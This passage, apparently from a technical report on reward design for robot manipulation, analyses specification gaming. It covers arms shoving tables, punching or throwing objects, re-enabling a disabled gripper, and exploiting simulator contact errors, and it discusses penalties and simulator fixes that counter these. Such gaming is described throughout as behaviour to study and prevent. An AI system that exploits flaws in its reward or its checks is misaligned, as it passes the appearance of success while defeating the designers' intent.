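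### Ending the attempt when the table moves

A designer could instead stop the attempt as soon as the table moves. FetchPush has no such rule.

Ending an attempt when the arm hits the table can backfire if the reward is −1 for every step before success. In the invented comparison of a grasp and a push, the push returned −18.5 on average. An arm that hit the table at step 5 would return −5, so it would learn to hit the table as soon as possible. Irpan tells a similar secondhand story about a colleague's agent that was meant to navigate a room. Leaving the room ended the attempt without a penalty, and the agent learned to leave because staying mostly brought negative rewards.

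The remedy is to add a penalty for the steps that the arm avoids. An attempt that ends at step 5 should lose another 45, for a total of −50, so that it is no better than failing for the full time. A penalty of 20 would be too small, even though the total of −25 is worse than a good push. An untrained arm fails nearly every time and scores −50, so it would at first do better by hitting the table, and it might never practise pushing long enough to find out that pushing scores higher.

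The designer also has to decide how much table movement to allow, because a table may shake slightly in normal use. A limit of 1 cm from the starting position is safer than a speed limit, which would let the arm push the table slowly over any distance. With the distance limit, the arm can gain at most 1 cm by moving the table.

*Specification Gaming Examples* includes an agent that exploited table movement despite a limit on force. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to play a pinball video game in which the player may nudge the table, but nudging too hard causes a "tilt" penalty. The network brought the ball close to a high-scoring switch without using the flippers, then nudged the table so that the ball kept passing back and forth over the switch, without ever causing a tilt. Nudging is legal in pinball, so this isn't quite the same as shoving a table that the designer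 assumed was fixed, but the limit on force did not stop the network from moving the table instead of using the flippers.

Penalising contact between the arm and the table is less reliable than measuring the table's movement. An arm could press down hard on the block and push sideways. If the block grips the table better than the table grips the floor, the table may slide even though the arm has touched only the block.

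### General penalties for side effects

All of these remedies require the designer to anticipate that the robot might move the table. Some researchers have looked for penalties that discourage unnecessary changes of any kind, so that the designer doesn't have to list what the robot should leave alone.

*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018, penalises an agent for making other states harder to reach. It compares the current state with a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing:

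penalty = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(current, s))

Here R(a, s) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from state a to state s. In one version, R is 1 if the agent can reach s at all and 0 if it can't. In another, R shrinks with each step needed to reach s. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a state twenty steps away has a reachability of 0.82.

In FetchPush, this penalty would depend on whether the arm could put the table back. A closed gripper on a fixed base can push a table away but may be unable to pull it back, so many arrangements of the scene would become unreachable and the penalty could be large. If the arm could return the table, it would incur no penalty under the first version and a reduced one under the second. The measure is therefore better suited to preventing permanent damage than to stopping the arm from moving the table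 at all.

*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, uses a set of auxiliary goals instead. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the return that the agent could still earn on that goal after taking action a in state s:

penalty = average over the goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

The absolute value bars mean that the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If one auxiliary goal is to touch a cup at the far end of the table, the penalty applies whether shoving the table makes that goal easier or harder. In the experiments, even randomly generated auxiliary goals were often enough to prevent unwanted side effects.

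Both penalties also apply to the task itself, since delivering the block changes the scene. The designer has to choose a weight low enough to let the arm move the block but high enough to stop it from moving the table. This is easier on a crowded table. With ten other objects on it, shoving the table moves all of them, while pushing the block moves only the block. FetchPush has a single block on a bare table, so the difference in how much the scene changes would be much smaller.

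The original experiments used small grid worlds, where a program can compute these quantities fairly easily. A robot arm has a continuous range of states, so the program would have to use learned estimates instead. Those estimates also need information about the table. A network that received only FetchPush's 25 numbers could detect a moving table only through the block's motion, and could not represent a cup at the far end.

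For a known problem like the table moving, a direct penalty is simpler. In a simulator, the designer can easily subtract from the reward an amount proportional to the table's distance from its starting position.

### Tables outside the simulator

Anchoring the table in simulation keeps a policy from moving it, but real tables can move. Sliding a 20 kg table on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.4 takes about 78 newtons, roughly the weight of an 8 kg object, and some robot arms can exert that much force. Training with an immovable table gives a policy no reason to avoid leaning on it or catching its edge. Those habits could shift a lighter table and spoil the task, even if the policy isn't exploiting the reward.

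UniROS offers its push task for both simulated and physical robots. The goals lie on top of a café table, in a 40 cm by 60 cm area whose coordinates are fixed in advance. If the robot pushes a real café table by 12 cm, those coordinates don't change, so a cube that moves with the table can come within the tolerance of its goal. The reward formula would score this as a success, just as it would in the simulator.

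A laboratory can bolt the table down so that the real scene matches the simulated one, but this isn't practical in a home or a busy workshop. For those settings, the designer could let the simulated table slide during training, vary its weight and friction between attempts, and penalise its movement. Training would then favour gentle contact with many kinds of table.

The physical robot also needs a way to detect a shift, such as a visual marker on the table that a camera fixed to the room can track. A camera mounted on the table would not be enough by itself because it moves with the table. If the table slides 3 cm, the block appears to stay in place, and a robot still using the old calibration will miss it by 3 cm.

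## Striking, throwing and dragging instead of grasping

Even with the table bolted down, an arm can move a block to its target without carrying it. It can push the block, drag it under a fingertip, hit it, or pick it up and throw it. A reward based on the block's position is the same for all of these methods if the block arrives at the same time. But the methods place very different demands on the robot, and those demands largely determine which one it learns first.

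### Five ways to move a block

| Contact | What the robot does | When contact ends |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | squeezes the block from two sides and carries it | the block stays where the robot put it |
| Push | presses on one side and follows the block | the block stops almost at once |
| Drag | presses down on the block, or hooks it, and pulls | the block stops almost at once |
| Strike | hits the block briefly | the block slides or rolls on |
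| Throw | speeds the block up in its grip, then lets go | the block flies on |

A hypothetical cube illustrates the differences. It weighs 200 grams, is 5 cm wide, and has a friction coefficient of 0.4 against the table and 0.8 against the robot's fingertips.

Pushing this cube takes about 0.8 newtons. Pushing almost anywhere on the back face moves it forward. An off-centre push also turns the cube, but the robot can correct the turn as it goes, because a slowly pushed cube stops when the hand stops.

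To drag the cube from above, a fingertip presses down with force P and pulls with at most 0.8·P. Pressing also increases the friction under the cube to 0.4·(P + 1.96), where 1.96 newtons is the cube's weight, so the cube moves only if P exceeds 1.96 newtons. If the fingertip were no rougher than the table, it would slip across the cube however hard it pressed. An arm that hooks a wrist or closed gripper behind the cube avoids this problem.

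A grasp needs little force too, about 1.2 newtons from each finger to hold the cube still in the air. The difficulty is in positioning the gripper accurately and closing the fingers at the right moment. A gripper that opens to 8 cm has 1.5 cm to spare on each side of the cube, but less than half a centimetre if the cube sits at 45 degrees to the fingers.

A strike doesn't need the fingers at all, but the robot loses control of the cube at once. A cube that leaves the hand at speed v slides a distance of

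d = v² / (2·μ·g)

where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. To slide 30 cm, the cube has to start at about 1.5 m/s. Since the distance grows with the square of the speed, a cube that starts 10% too fast goes more than 6 cm too far and misses a target with a 5 cm tolerance.

Throws are just as sensitive to speed, and they also depend on the timing of the release. Throwing the cube 50 cm at an angle of 45 degrees requires a speed of about 2.2 m/s. An arm that picks an action 25 times a second, as in OpenAI's tasks, can time the release only to the nearest 0.04 seconds, and the hand travels almost 9 cm in that time.

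### Why random movement finds pushes first

In OpenAI's early experiments, the pick-and-place policy needed the advantage of starting from a grasp, but the pushing policy didn't. Research on grasping helps explain why. *Improving Data Efficiency of Self-supervised Learning for Robotic Grasping* (2019) reports that only 3% of random grasp attempts succeeded. The probability of catching an object with a purely random arm movement is even lower, almost zero, according to *open ended learning in robotics* from ISIR, a robotics institute in Paris.

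One reason is that the hand often misses the object. *Automatically Generating Grasps with QD* covers "quality diversity" methods, which search for many different good solutions instead of a single best one. About half of the randomly sampled attempts never touched the object, even in the more favourable settings. *Quality Diversity under Sparse Reward and Sparse Interaction* (2023) tested a search guided by where the gripper first touches the object, and notes that even exploring every such point doesn't guarantee a successful grasp.

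The requirements for a grasp multiply. Suppose, to invent some more numbers, that a random movement touches the cube half the time, that the fingers straddle it in one in twenty of those cases, and that they happen to close during the right 3 steps out of 50. The chance of a grasp is then

0.5 × 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.0015

In 10,000 attempts, the hand would touch the cube 5,000 times and close around it 15 times. Most of the other contacts would move the cube, and each movement could change a reward based on the cube's state.

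If the gripper closed automatically at the right moment, the 15 grasps would become 250. Researchers have built in this kind of help. For *RoboNet* (2019), a shared collection of data from several types of robot, unaided random movement produced too few grasps for a learning algorithm to model. The random movements could therefore include a fixed rule that closed the gripper whenever the hand came close to the table and opened it again if the arm rose without carrying anything.

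In *Learning and Acting in Peripersonal Space* (2018), the robot's gripper closed by reflex when an object triggered it, much as a baby's hand closes on a finger. The robot began by learning to reach for objects. Its reaches usually displaced them, but occasionally the reflex produced an accidental grasp. These grasps were too rare to learn from directly, so the robot first practised bumping objects in a way that triggered the reflex.

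The shortage of early successes affects grasping more than throwing. Morel, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022) point out in *Automatic Acquisition of a Repertoire of Diverse Grasping Trajectories through Behavior Shaping* that in earlier ball-throwing experiments every random policy sent the ball somewhere, even if the robot only dropped it, so the search could improve on poor throws. Most random grasping policies failed to engage the object, so the search had nothing to improve.

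Morel and colleagues dealt with this by also searching for variety in simpler outcomes, including where the object ended up, so pushing served as a step towards grasping. For Baxter, a robot whose arms have seven joints, each candidate movement consisted of 22 numbers, which set three poses of one arm and the moment when the gripper closed. In simulation with a mug, about a quarter of the movements tried after 400 generations were successful grasps. The movements ran without correction from sensors, and on the physical robot their success rate ranged from 30% for the mug to 8% for a gamepad and a toy bowling pin.

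A search for variety keeps looking for new outcomes after it finds a push. Training on a single reward based on the object's state provides much less incentive to keep looking, because a push that reaches the goal already gets most of the available reward.

### The hand, the nail and the hammer

The best-known story about striking is secondhand, like the one about the falling table. Irpan heard it in a talk by a researcher who was training a simulated robot hand to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. The first reward depended on how far the nail had gone into its hole, and the hand punched the nail in without using the hammer. The researchers then added a reward for picking up the hammer and retrained the policy. After retraining, the hand picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail.

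Three conditions separate the methods:

| Method | Nail goes in | Hand picks up hammer | Hand still holds hammer at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punching | yes | no | no |
| Throwing the hammer | yes | yes | no |
| Hammering | yes | yes | yes |

The first reward was an object-state reward that depended only on the nail. The second also rewarded picking up the hammer, and the hand did pick it up. But this addition constrained only the first stage of the task. Nothing in Irpan's account suggests that the reward required the hand to keep holding the hammer while driving the nail.

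Throwing was probably also easy to discover by then, because loosening the fingers during a swing produces a throw, while hammering requires a grip that survives the impact. A thrown hammer can still deliver a useful blow, since a half-kilogram hammer moving at 4 m/s carries 4 joules whether or not a hand is holding it. The main advantage of holding on is being able to strike again.

The exact form of the added reward would have mattered, but Irpan doesn't give it. Suppose driving the nail all the way in earns 100 points and picking up the hammer earns 10 points once. Punching then earns 100, while throwing and hammering both earn 110. If the hand instead earned 1 point for every step it held the hammer, it would lose points by letting go early. A hand that picked up the hammer at step 10 and threw it at step 20 would earn 110, and one that held on until step 50 would earn 140. Even this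 wouldn't guarantee hammering, because the hand could also earn 140 by holding the hammer and knocking the nail in with its wrist.

It is also unclear whether the throw was the best method under the second reward. If it drove the nail only partway in, repeated hammering would have earned more, and the throw would be another case of training getting stuck on a mediocre method. The punch is a clearer case of a shortcut, since the hand drove in the nail without needing the hammer.

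More recent staged rewards cover more of a task than the reward for picking up the hammer did. The one in Support2Sim, for example, runs from approaching an object to releasing it. However, the designer must still decide which conditions from one stage have to remain true in the next.

### The disabled gripper

Removing the robot's ability to grasp doesn't always work either. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments by Ecarlat and colleagues with a robot arm and a small box on a table. The experimenters wanted a large collection of controllers that would move the box to as many different places on the table as possible. They didn't specify how the arm should move it.

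They used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user divides the possible outcomes into cells, such as small regions of the table. The algorithm makes random changes to existing controllers, tests the results, and keeps the best controller for each cell. A controller that moves the box somewhere new fills an empty cell, so the algorithm keeps it even if its method is clumsy. When the robot's gripper worked, MAP-Elites found some controllers that grasped the box and others that tossed it into a nearby basket.

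The experimenters later disabled the gripper so that it could no longer open and close. They expected the arm to manage only clumsy pushes. Instead, MAP-Elites found a way to grasp the box, which a sequence of images shows in four steps:

1. The arm starts with its gripper closed.
2. It pushes the box towards its own base.
3. It moves the gripper closer to the base, then sweeps quickly across the table. The impact with the box forces the fingers apart, and they grip the box.
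4. It lifts the gripper away to a new position, still holding the box.

The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions. Lehman and colleagues concluded that the algorithm had in effect re-enabled the gripper and undermined the experimenters' intent. They classed the case as evolution exposing and exploiting an unknown bug, rather than as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations.

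The evidence for the disabled gripper case is much better than for the hammer story. Three of the four people who wrote the original workshop paper also contributed to the collection, which includes images and a link to a video. *Specification Gaming Examples* attributes the case to the 2015 workshop paper, but Lehman and colleagues describe the disabled gripper as a follow-up. They don't report how many controllers used the trick or how many trials it took to find.

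They also don't explain how the experimenters disabled the gripper, which matters for preventing the trick. If the experimenters only stopped the controller from commanding the fingers, an impact could still have opened the gripper. Fixing the fingers to the hand, or removing their joints from a simulated model, would have prevented this. A designer who locks a gripper to force an arm to push should check that an impact can't open it.

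The search for variety probably helped as well. A held box can go to places that a pushed box can't easily reach, so the forced grasp would have filled many empty cells. Under an ordinary reward for one target on the table, a push might have been enough, and training might never have found the forced grasp. However, MAP-Elites doesn't find grasps reliably. In a comparison by Morel and colleagues, it was generally unsuccessful at grasping a mug with a working gripper. They suggested that the algorithm had spread its effort over too large a space of possible outcomes. In the tests described in *Automatically Generating Grasps with QD*, a variant that prioritizes solutions that have already succeeded outperformed MAP-Elites and the other methods by a large margin.

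Lehman and colleagues also describe an older case, in which a motor was disabled by accident. In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to steer a simulated arm to a point in mid-air. After a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long as before. A bug had completely disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm couldn't turn directly towards distant targets. It still reached them by repeatedly moving its elbow slowly away from the target and whipping it back, which turned the whole robot a little each time through inertia. This wasn't strictly an indirect shortcut, since the arm had no object to move, but it also shows that a robot can use momentum in place of a disabled motor.

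### Rolling, tipping and tossing

Other reports describe milder departures from the intended method, like the rolling in FetchPush. Irpan describes an arm that was supposed to lift a Lego brick but tipped it over, because the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face.

*Specification Gaming Examples* includes a simulated pancake-making robot from 2018 that threw its pancake as high as possible to maximise the pancake's time off the ground. A pancake thrown upwards at 5 m/s returns to its starting height after about a second, but holding the pan level would keep it off the ground for the whole attempt. If the reward measured only time off the ground, training therefore happened to find a method that earned less than barely moving would have.

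The same list describes a four-legged robot that was supposed to carry a ball on its back. Instead, it let the ball drop into a leg joint and wiggled across the floor with the ball wedged there. This robot had no arm, but the case resembles dragging an object with a wrist or forearm, because the robot held the ball with a part of its body that the designer hadn't considered.

These accounts describe what a trained policy did, but none reports how many training runs ended the same way or in what share of attempts the robot used the method. A video of a robot knocking or dragging one object can show that the method is possible, but not whether the policy relies on it.

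A program could use a simulator's contact data to produce the missing counts. It could label an attempt as a grasp if both fingers hold the block above the table, and as a drag if the hand pulls the block along the table. A block that keeps sliding after the hand leaves it has been struck or pushed too fast, and one that flies free has been thrown. Recording which part of the robot touched the block would distinguish fingertip pushes from wrist pushes. FetchPickAndPlace would be a good place to start because some of its targets lie on the table, where the arm can earn the reward with or without a grasp.

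Morel and colleagues used a test of this kind to decide what counted as a grasp. The gripper had to touch the object shortly after closing, while the object was still on the table, and the object had to end up stable in the air. They also limited how far the simulated bodies could overlap, to exclude unrealistic grasps.

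## Exploiting errors in simulated contact

Morel and colleagues had to limit overlap because physics simulators let solid objects occupy the same space and then push them apart. When an arm presses a block into a simulated table, the simulator may push the block out with a force that no real table would exert, and this may carry the block to its target.

### How a simulator handles contact

MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the engine's manual, describes a cycle that simulators typically repeat hundreds of times per simulated second:

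1. The program detects overlap. It skips pairs of bodies that are too far apart to touch. For each remaining pair it finds a contact point, the direction at right angles to the surfaces, and a distance, which is negative if the bodies overlap.
2. It computes forces that push overlapping bodies apart, and friction forces that resist sliding.
3. It advances time by one short step, h. The forces give each body an acceleration, which changes its velocity, and the new velocity changes its position.

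Overlap, or *interpenetration*, can occur in the third step because bodies keep moving between checks. A finger travelling at 1 m/s moves 2 mm in a 2-millisecond time step, so it can be 2 mm inside a block before the program first detects the contact. Algoryx's *Creating stable simulations*, a guide to a commercial physics engine, warns that speeds too high for the time step and the size of the bodies can cause penetration.

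The second step also allows overlap, in this case by design. In a *soft contact* model, the force separating two bodies depends on how far they overlap, so a block at rest on a table has to sink in slightly before the table can support it. Contacts in MuJoCo are always soft, although a user can make them very stiff. The manual's justification is that all real materials deform a little and that robots often have soft fingertips. Problems arise when the simulated surfaces deform much more than the real ones or spring back differently.

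The manual's page on MuJoCo's solver parameters gives a formula for the overlap of a body at rest, which holds when the contact's strength is constant:

overlap = a·(1 − d)·τ²·ζ²

Here a is the acceleration that the body would have without the contact. The *impedance* d, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the contact resists. The *time constant* τ sets how quickly the contact reduces the overlap, and the *damping ratio* ζ sets how much the body bounces. By default, τ is 0.02 seconds, ζ is 1, and d rises from 0.9 to 0.95 over the first millimetre of overlap. For a block under gravity, a is 9.81 m/s², so the block sinks in by 0.2 to 0.4 mm, whatever its weight.

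That overlap is too small to matter in most tasks, but pressing on an object makes it much larger, especially if the object is light. If a finger pushes down on a 50-gram block with 10 newtons, a rises to about 210 m/s² and the overlap to about 4 mm, assuming a single contact point between the block and the table.

These defaults also matter outside MuJoCo. Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* explains that this newer engine can use MuJoCo's solver and defaults to the same time constant and damping ratio if the user gives no positive stiffness or damping. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model* describes the same convention in the Genesis simulator.

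Simulated friction is approximate too. Unless the user sets priorities, MuJoCo gives each pair of touching bodies the higher of their two friction coefficients. A slippery block between rubbery fingers therefore gets the friction of rubber and is easier to hold than it should be.

### Energy stored in an overlap

The simplest soft contact is a linear spring. With k for its stiffness and δ for the overlap, it pushes back with a force of k·δ and stores an energy of

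E = ½·k·δ²

Suppose an arm presses a 50-gram box 5 mm into a table whose contact stiffness is 10,000 newtons per metre. The contact pushes back with 50 newtons and stores 0.125 joules. If the arm lets go suddenly and the box gets all of this energy, it rises by

0.125 / (0.05 × 9.81) ≈ 0.25 m

The same box would overlap the table by only 0.05 mm under its own weight, so nothing would look wrong until the arm pressed on the box.

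The arm supplied this energy by pressing, so the simulator hasn't created any. The error is in how much energy the contact can store. Pressing with force F stores F²/(2k), so the stored energy falls as the stiffness k rises. If the real contact were a thousand times stiffer, pressing with 50 newtons would store a thousandth of the energy and lift the box by a quarter of a millimetre.

Advancing time in steps can also create energy. The program computes the force at the start of each step and applies it for the whole step, even if the bodies would have separated partway through. The next table shows what happens when the same box is released from a 5 mm overlap and the simulator updates velocity and then position in the usual way. The calculation leaves out gravity during the release.

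| Stiffness | Time step | Energy of the box | Height it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 N/m | exact solution | 0.125 J | 25 cm |
| 10,000 N/m | 0.5 ms | 0.127 J | 26 cm |
| 10,000 N/m | 2 ms | 0.144 J | 29 cm |
| 100,000 N/m | exact solution | 1.25 J | 2.5 m |
| 100,000 N/m | 2 ms | 10 J | 20 m |

In the last row, the force should push the box out of the table in about one millisecond, but the simulator applies it at full strength for two milliseconds. The box therefore leaves with eight times the energy stored in the spring. Stiffer contact can make this error worse unless the time step is also shortened.

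MuJoCo solves for all the contact forces together instead of treating each contact as a plain spring. According to its manual, spring-damper contacts are "plagued by instabilities" because they ignore the other forces on a body and so make a new error at every step. By default, MuJoCo also requires the time constant to be at least twice the time step. A policy could exploit contact errors in a cruder simulator, or in one with badly chosen settings.

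### The box that went over the wall

A possible case of such a launch appears in *Creativity in Robot Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Vargas, Bhoite and Barati Farimani (2019). They modified FetchSlide, OpenAI's puck-striking task, by enlarging the table, adding a barrier and letting the gripper open and close. The arm had to move a 2 kg box to within 5 cm of a target. There were three versions:

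| Version | Barrier | Distance to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Ditch | 2 cm deep and 2.5 cm wide, 26 cm away | 25 to 55 cm |
| Wall | 3 cm high and 1 cm wide, 28 cm away | 25 to 55 cm |
| Wall with nearer targets | the same kind of wall | 10 to 70 cm |

All distances are measured along the table from the gripper's starting point. In the first two versions, the target was always out of the arm's reach, and a box that slid or rolled would hit the wall or fall into the ditch.

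The reward was −1 for each step until the box reached the target. An attempt lasted 60 steps, or 2.76 seconds, so a complete failure scored −60. The best realistic score was about −10, since the gripper needed about six steps to reach the box and another four or five to send it over the barrier. Vargas and colleagues trained the arm with hindsight experience replay for 100 million steps on each version, which is about 1.7 million full-length attempts, or 53 days of continuous motion.

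The researchers expected the arm to learn to throw. Instead, it first learned to punch, pressing the box against the table and releasing it so that it flew over the barrier. They call this creative and say that the arm used the flexible box's stored elastic energy "to catapult the box over the constraint". The arm had to discover the behaviour from the box's motion alone, because none of its 25 input numbers described the box's elasticity, weight or friction.

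Later in training the arm also learned to grasp the box and throw it. Throwing often scored higher than punching, especially in the Wall version, where the wall blocked short punches at nearby targets. The arm was more likely to punch when the target was farther away. At distances where both methods worked, Vargas and colleagues found no clear rule for which one the arm chose. Their analysis used about 500,000 test attempts for each version, so this case is far better documented than the stories about the table and the hammer.

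Most attempts succeeded on the first or second punch. If a punch failed but left the box within reach, the arm tried again until time ran out. A box that landed past the barrier but off the target was out of reach, so a hasty punch could make the whole attempt fail. In the Ditch version the arm succeeded about equally often across the range of targets, while in the Wall version it succeeded more often with targets close to the wall.

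### Could soft contact have thrown the box?

Vargas and colleagues don't describe making the box deformable, and an ordinary MuJoCo box is rigid. The apparent flexibility may have been the box sinking into the table or the fingers. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. What follows is inferred from MuJoCo's documentation and doesn't fit the default settings well.

Lifting a 2 kg box over a 3 cm wall takes at least 0.59 joules. The linear spring in the earlier example could store that much if the arm pressed the box about 11 mm into the table, with a force of about 108 newtons. But that spring has no damping, and MuJoCo's contacts do. A damping ratio of 1 is *critical damping*, the least that lets a spring return to rest without overshooting. If the arm lets go when the overlap is p, the remaining overlap after t seconds is approximately

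p·(1 + t/τ)·e^(−t/τ)

The box rises quickly at first and then slows down. A contact can push the box but can't pull it back, so the box leaves the table only if this formula would slow it more sharply than gravity does. The sharpest slowing is p/(e²·τ²), so for the box to leave the table, p has to exceed

e²·τ²·g = 7.39 × 0.0004 × 9.81 ≈ 0.029 m

With the default settings, the arm would have to press the box almost 3 cm into the table before the box left the surface at all, and deeper for it to clear the wall. By MuJoCo's formula for resting overlap, that would take a force of about 2,900 newtons. With these settings, the example box that rose 25 cm from a plain spring would only settle back onto the surface.

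Soft contact could still explain the catapult if the simulation used bouncier settings. A damping ratio below 1 makes contacts springy, and MuJoCo also accepts a format that lets users set the damping to zero for perfectly elastic collisions. Vargas and colleagues don't give their contact settings.

The fingers may also have supplied much of the energy directly. A finger pressing on a tilted box can squeeze it out sideways, like a wet cherry stone pinched between two fingers, and a moving finger can flick the box upwards. Neither requires the contact to store energy, and a real arm might do something similar.

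Logging the overlap in the steps before each launch would help separate these explanations, as would retesting the trained arm with stiffer or more heavily damped contacts. If the box then stopped flying, the punch would probably depend on the contact model. Vargas and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation and named the simulation's quality as a limitation. They therefore can't say whether a real box would have cleared the wall, which is a separate question from whether a designer should object to the punch.

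### Grasps and insertions that depend on overlap

A policy could also use overlap to hold an object. In a soft contact model, a finger presses harder the deeper it sinks into an object, which raises the limit on friction. Fingers that overlap the object from several sides might therefore hold it in a position no real hand could reach.

Insertion requires even more accurate contact simulation. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, trained a simulated arm to put pegs into holes only 0.5 to 0.6 mm wider than the pegs. If the simulator lets a peg overlap the wall of the hole by 1 mm, the peg can slide in where a real hole would block it. They warn that agents can exploit inaccurate collisions in this way and learn policies that are unlikely to work on a real robot.

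Such warnings are easier to find than measurements. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 learning-based methods for robot hands. Most papers don't report how far the hand sinks into the object, and those that do measure it on a pose or trajectory planned in advance, not during the motion the policy produces. BimanGrasp, which does report penetration, computes grasps for two hands and rejects any with more than 1.5 mm of total overlap. Penetration was still the main cause of failed grasps. Abuelsamen also notes that the depth depends on the chosen contact softness as well as the physics engine. Without measurements from trained policies, nobody can say how common these shortcuts are.

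Worse performance on a real robot doesn't by itself show that a policy exploited errors in simulated contact. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy succeeded more often in simulation than on the physical arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points. The policy succeeded only in simulation in 57 paired trials, and only on the real robot in 10. But some of the difference arose because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place.

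Simulated contact can also be good enough for policies to work on real robots. *InsertAnything* (2026) trained a policy entirely in simulation, on a single task with a hexagonal part, and it succeeded in 95% of trials across eight new insertion tasks on a real robot. The policy used force readings from the fingertips to search for the right alignment, so it didn't need the hole's exact position. The policies in *Closing the Reality Gap* also trained only in simulation, using a simulator that modelled the hand's touch sensors and motor imperfections. They controlled grip force on a real five-fingered hand without further training.

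### Discarding attempts with deep overlap

Tang and colleagues' remedy, the *simulation-aware policy update*, changes how much the learner trusts each attempt. A program takes 1,000 points on and inside the peg, finds which of them lie inside the material around the hole, and records the greatest depth, D. It then applies two rules:

- If D is more than 1 mm, the learner ignores the attempt's return.
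- Otherwise, it multiplies the return by 1 − tanh(D/ε), where ε is a constant.

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so an attempt without overlap keeps its full return, and the return falls as the overlap deepens. If ε were 1 mm, for example, the return would be multiplied by 0.80 at a depth of 0.2 mm, by 0.54 at 0.5 mm and by 0.24 at 1 mm.

Tang and colleagues compared four versions: neither rule, only the first, only the second, and both. They ran 1,000 simulated trials of each version for each of five random seeds. They also recalculated the success rates under stricter conditions, the strictest of which counted only insertions with less than 0.5 mm of overlap. With both rules, the policy succeeded in 84.9% to 87.6% of trials, depending on the condition. None of the other three versions exceeded 40%, either when every success counted or under the strictest condition.

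This is good evidence that the two rules work together, but weaker evidence that the policy trained without them was exploiting overlap. If it had been, it should have scored well when every success counted, and it didn't. Perhaps the faulty collisions mostly made the returns misleading, so the policy learned neither a shortcut nor a proper insertion.

On a physical arm, the complete system succeeded in 100 of 120 insertions. Almost all the failures came from parts slipping in the gripper or wedging in the hole. The real-robot trials didn't test the overlap rules separately from the system's new reward, training curriculum and correction for errors in the arm's movements.

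The method takes extra computation and discards some attempts. It also needs exact 3D models of both parts. It checks only the pair of bodies that the designer chose, so a peg might pass even if the gripper's fingers were deep inside it.

The second rule works as intended only when returns are positive. Multiplying a return of −38 by 0.24 raises it to about −9. With a reward of −1 per step, like the one in FetchPush, the rule would therefore encourage overlap up to the 1 mm limit. A designer could avoid this by adding a constant that makes every return positive before multiplying.

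### Charging the policy for penetration

A more direct remedy is to subtract something from the reward whenever bodies overlap. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DexRepNet++*, do this when training a simulated hand to grasp objects. With D for the combined depth of overlap with the object and the table, counted as negative when bodies overlap, their penalty at each step is

max(0.01·(1 − e^(−D)), −100)

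They don't state the unit for D, but the other numbers in their reward make sense if it is millimetres. The penalty is then very small at first and grows quickly:

| Combined overlap | Penalty per step |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | −0.02 |
| 5 mm | −1.5 |
| 7 mm | −11 |
| 8 mm | −30 |
| 10 mm | −100 |

The hand also receives 20 points per step for holding the object within 5 cm of its target, or 10 points within 10 cm, but only while the penalty is above −30. The bonus therefore stops once the overlap reaches about 8 mm. At 7 mm, the hand would still gain 20 points and lose 11. If these units are right, the reward discourages extreme overlap, but moderate overlap would still increase the total reward whenever it helped the hand deliver the object.

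One reason to keep a penalty on overlap lenient is that, in a soft contact model, the fingers can't squeeze an object without overlapping it, so the penalty also penalizes a firm grip. If it starts too early or grows too steeply, the hand may learn to hold objects loosely or to avoid touching them, much as OpenAI's arm learned to leave the box alone. The program also has to compute the depth of overlap throughout each attempt to apply the penalty.

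Liu and colleagues report grasping success of up to 85% on a real hand, less than five percentage points below their simulated results. This suggests that the policy wasn't relying on deep overlap, but the penalty may not be the reason. They also began training from human demonstrations, and their main contribution was a new way of representing the object's shape for the policy. They left the penalty out of their rewards for turning an object in the hand and for passing it to another hand.

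### Stiffer contacts and shorter time steps

A designer can make the simulated contact more accurate instead of changing the reward. In MuJoCo, the resting overlap is proportional to the square of the time constant τ, so halving τ reduces the overlap by three quarters. With a time step of 2 milliseconds, the shortest time constant that MuJoCo normally allows is 4 milliseconds, a fifth of the default. The block that sank in by 0.2 to 0.4 mm would then sink in by less than 0.02 mm.

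To go further, the designer has to shorten the time step. Halving it doubles the number of steps needed to simulate the same amount of time. Tang and colleagues ran their simulator at 120 steps per second, the highest rate they considered practical with their hardware. At that rate, a peg moving at 10 cm/s covers 0.8 mm per step, which is more than the clearance of their holes. They needed a check on overlap partly because time steps short enough to prevent it were impractical on their hardware.

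Stiff contacts also make the equations harder to solve accurately, according to Genesis's documentation. A solver that stops early leaves errors in the contact forces. MuJoCo offers an extra calculation that reduces the slow slipping of held objects, but its manual describes this as an ad hoc correction that sometimes makes complicated contacts unstable.

In September 2026, MuJoCo added an integrator (the part of the program that advances time) that keeps stiff contacts stable at any time step. If a contact is too stiff for the time step and would rebound on impact, the integrator by default replaces it with the stiffest spring that won't bounce. This adds damping, which increases as the time step gets longer relative to the time constant. The integrator would make launches like the one in the spring example less likely, but too much damping also makes a simulation inaccurate. The developers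 describe the feature as new and subject to change.

### Randomising the physics

A shortcut that depends on a particular error may stop working if the error keeps changing. In *domain randomisation*, the program draws new values for quantities such as friction, damping and stiffness during training, and the policy has to succeed with all of them.

The spring example shows why randomising the stiffness can help. Suppose the arm always presses on the 50-gram box with 50 newtons and launches it at 45 degrees. The box flies about 1 m at a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, and about 25 cm at 20,000. If the policy can't infer the stiffness, it will usually miss a target with a 5 cm tolerance. A grasp depends much less on the exact stiffness, so randomisation makes grasping more attractive by comparison.

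The range has to be wide enough and in the right place. If every simulated table is much softer than a real one, the arm may learn a launch that works on all of them. A policy that can try several times might also adjust its aim after seeing where the object landed on the first try, as the arm in the wall experiment could have done.

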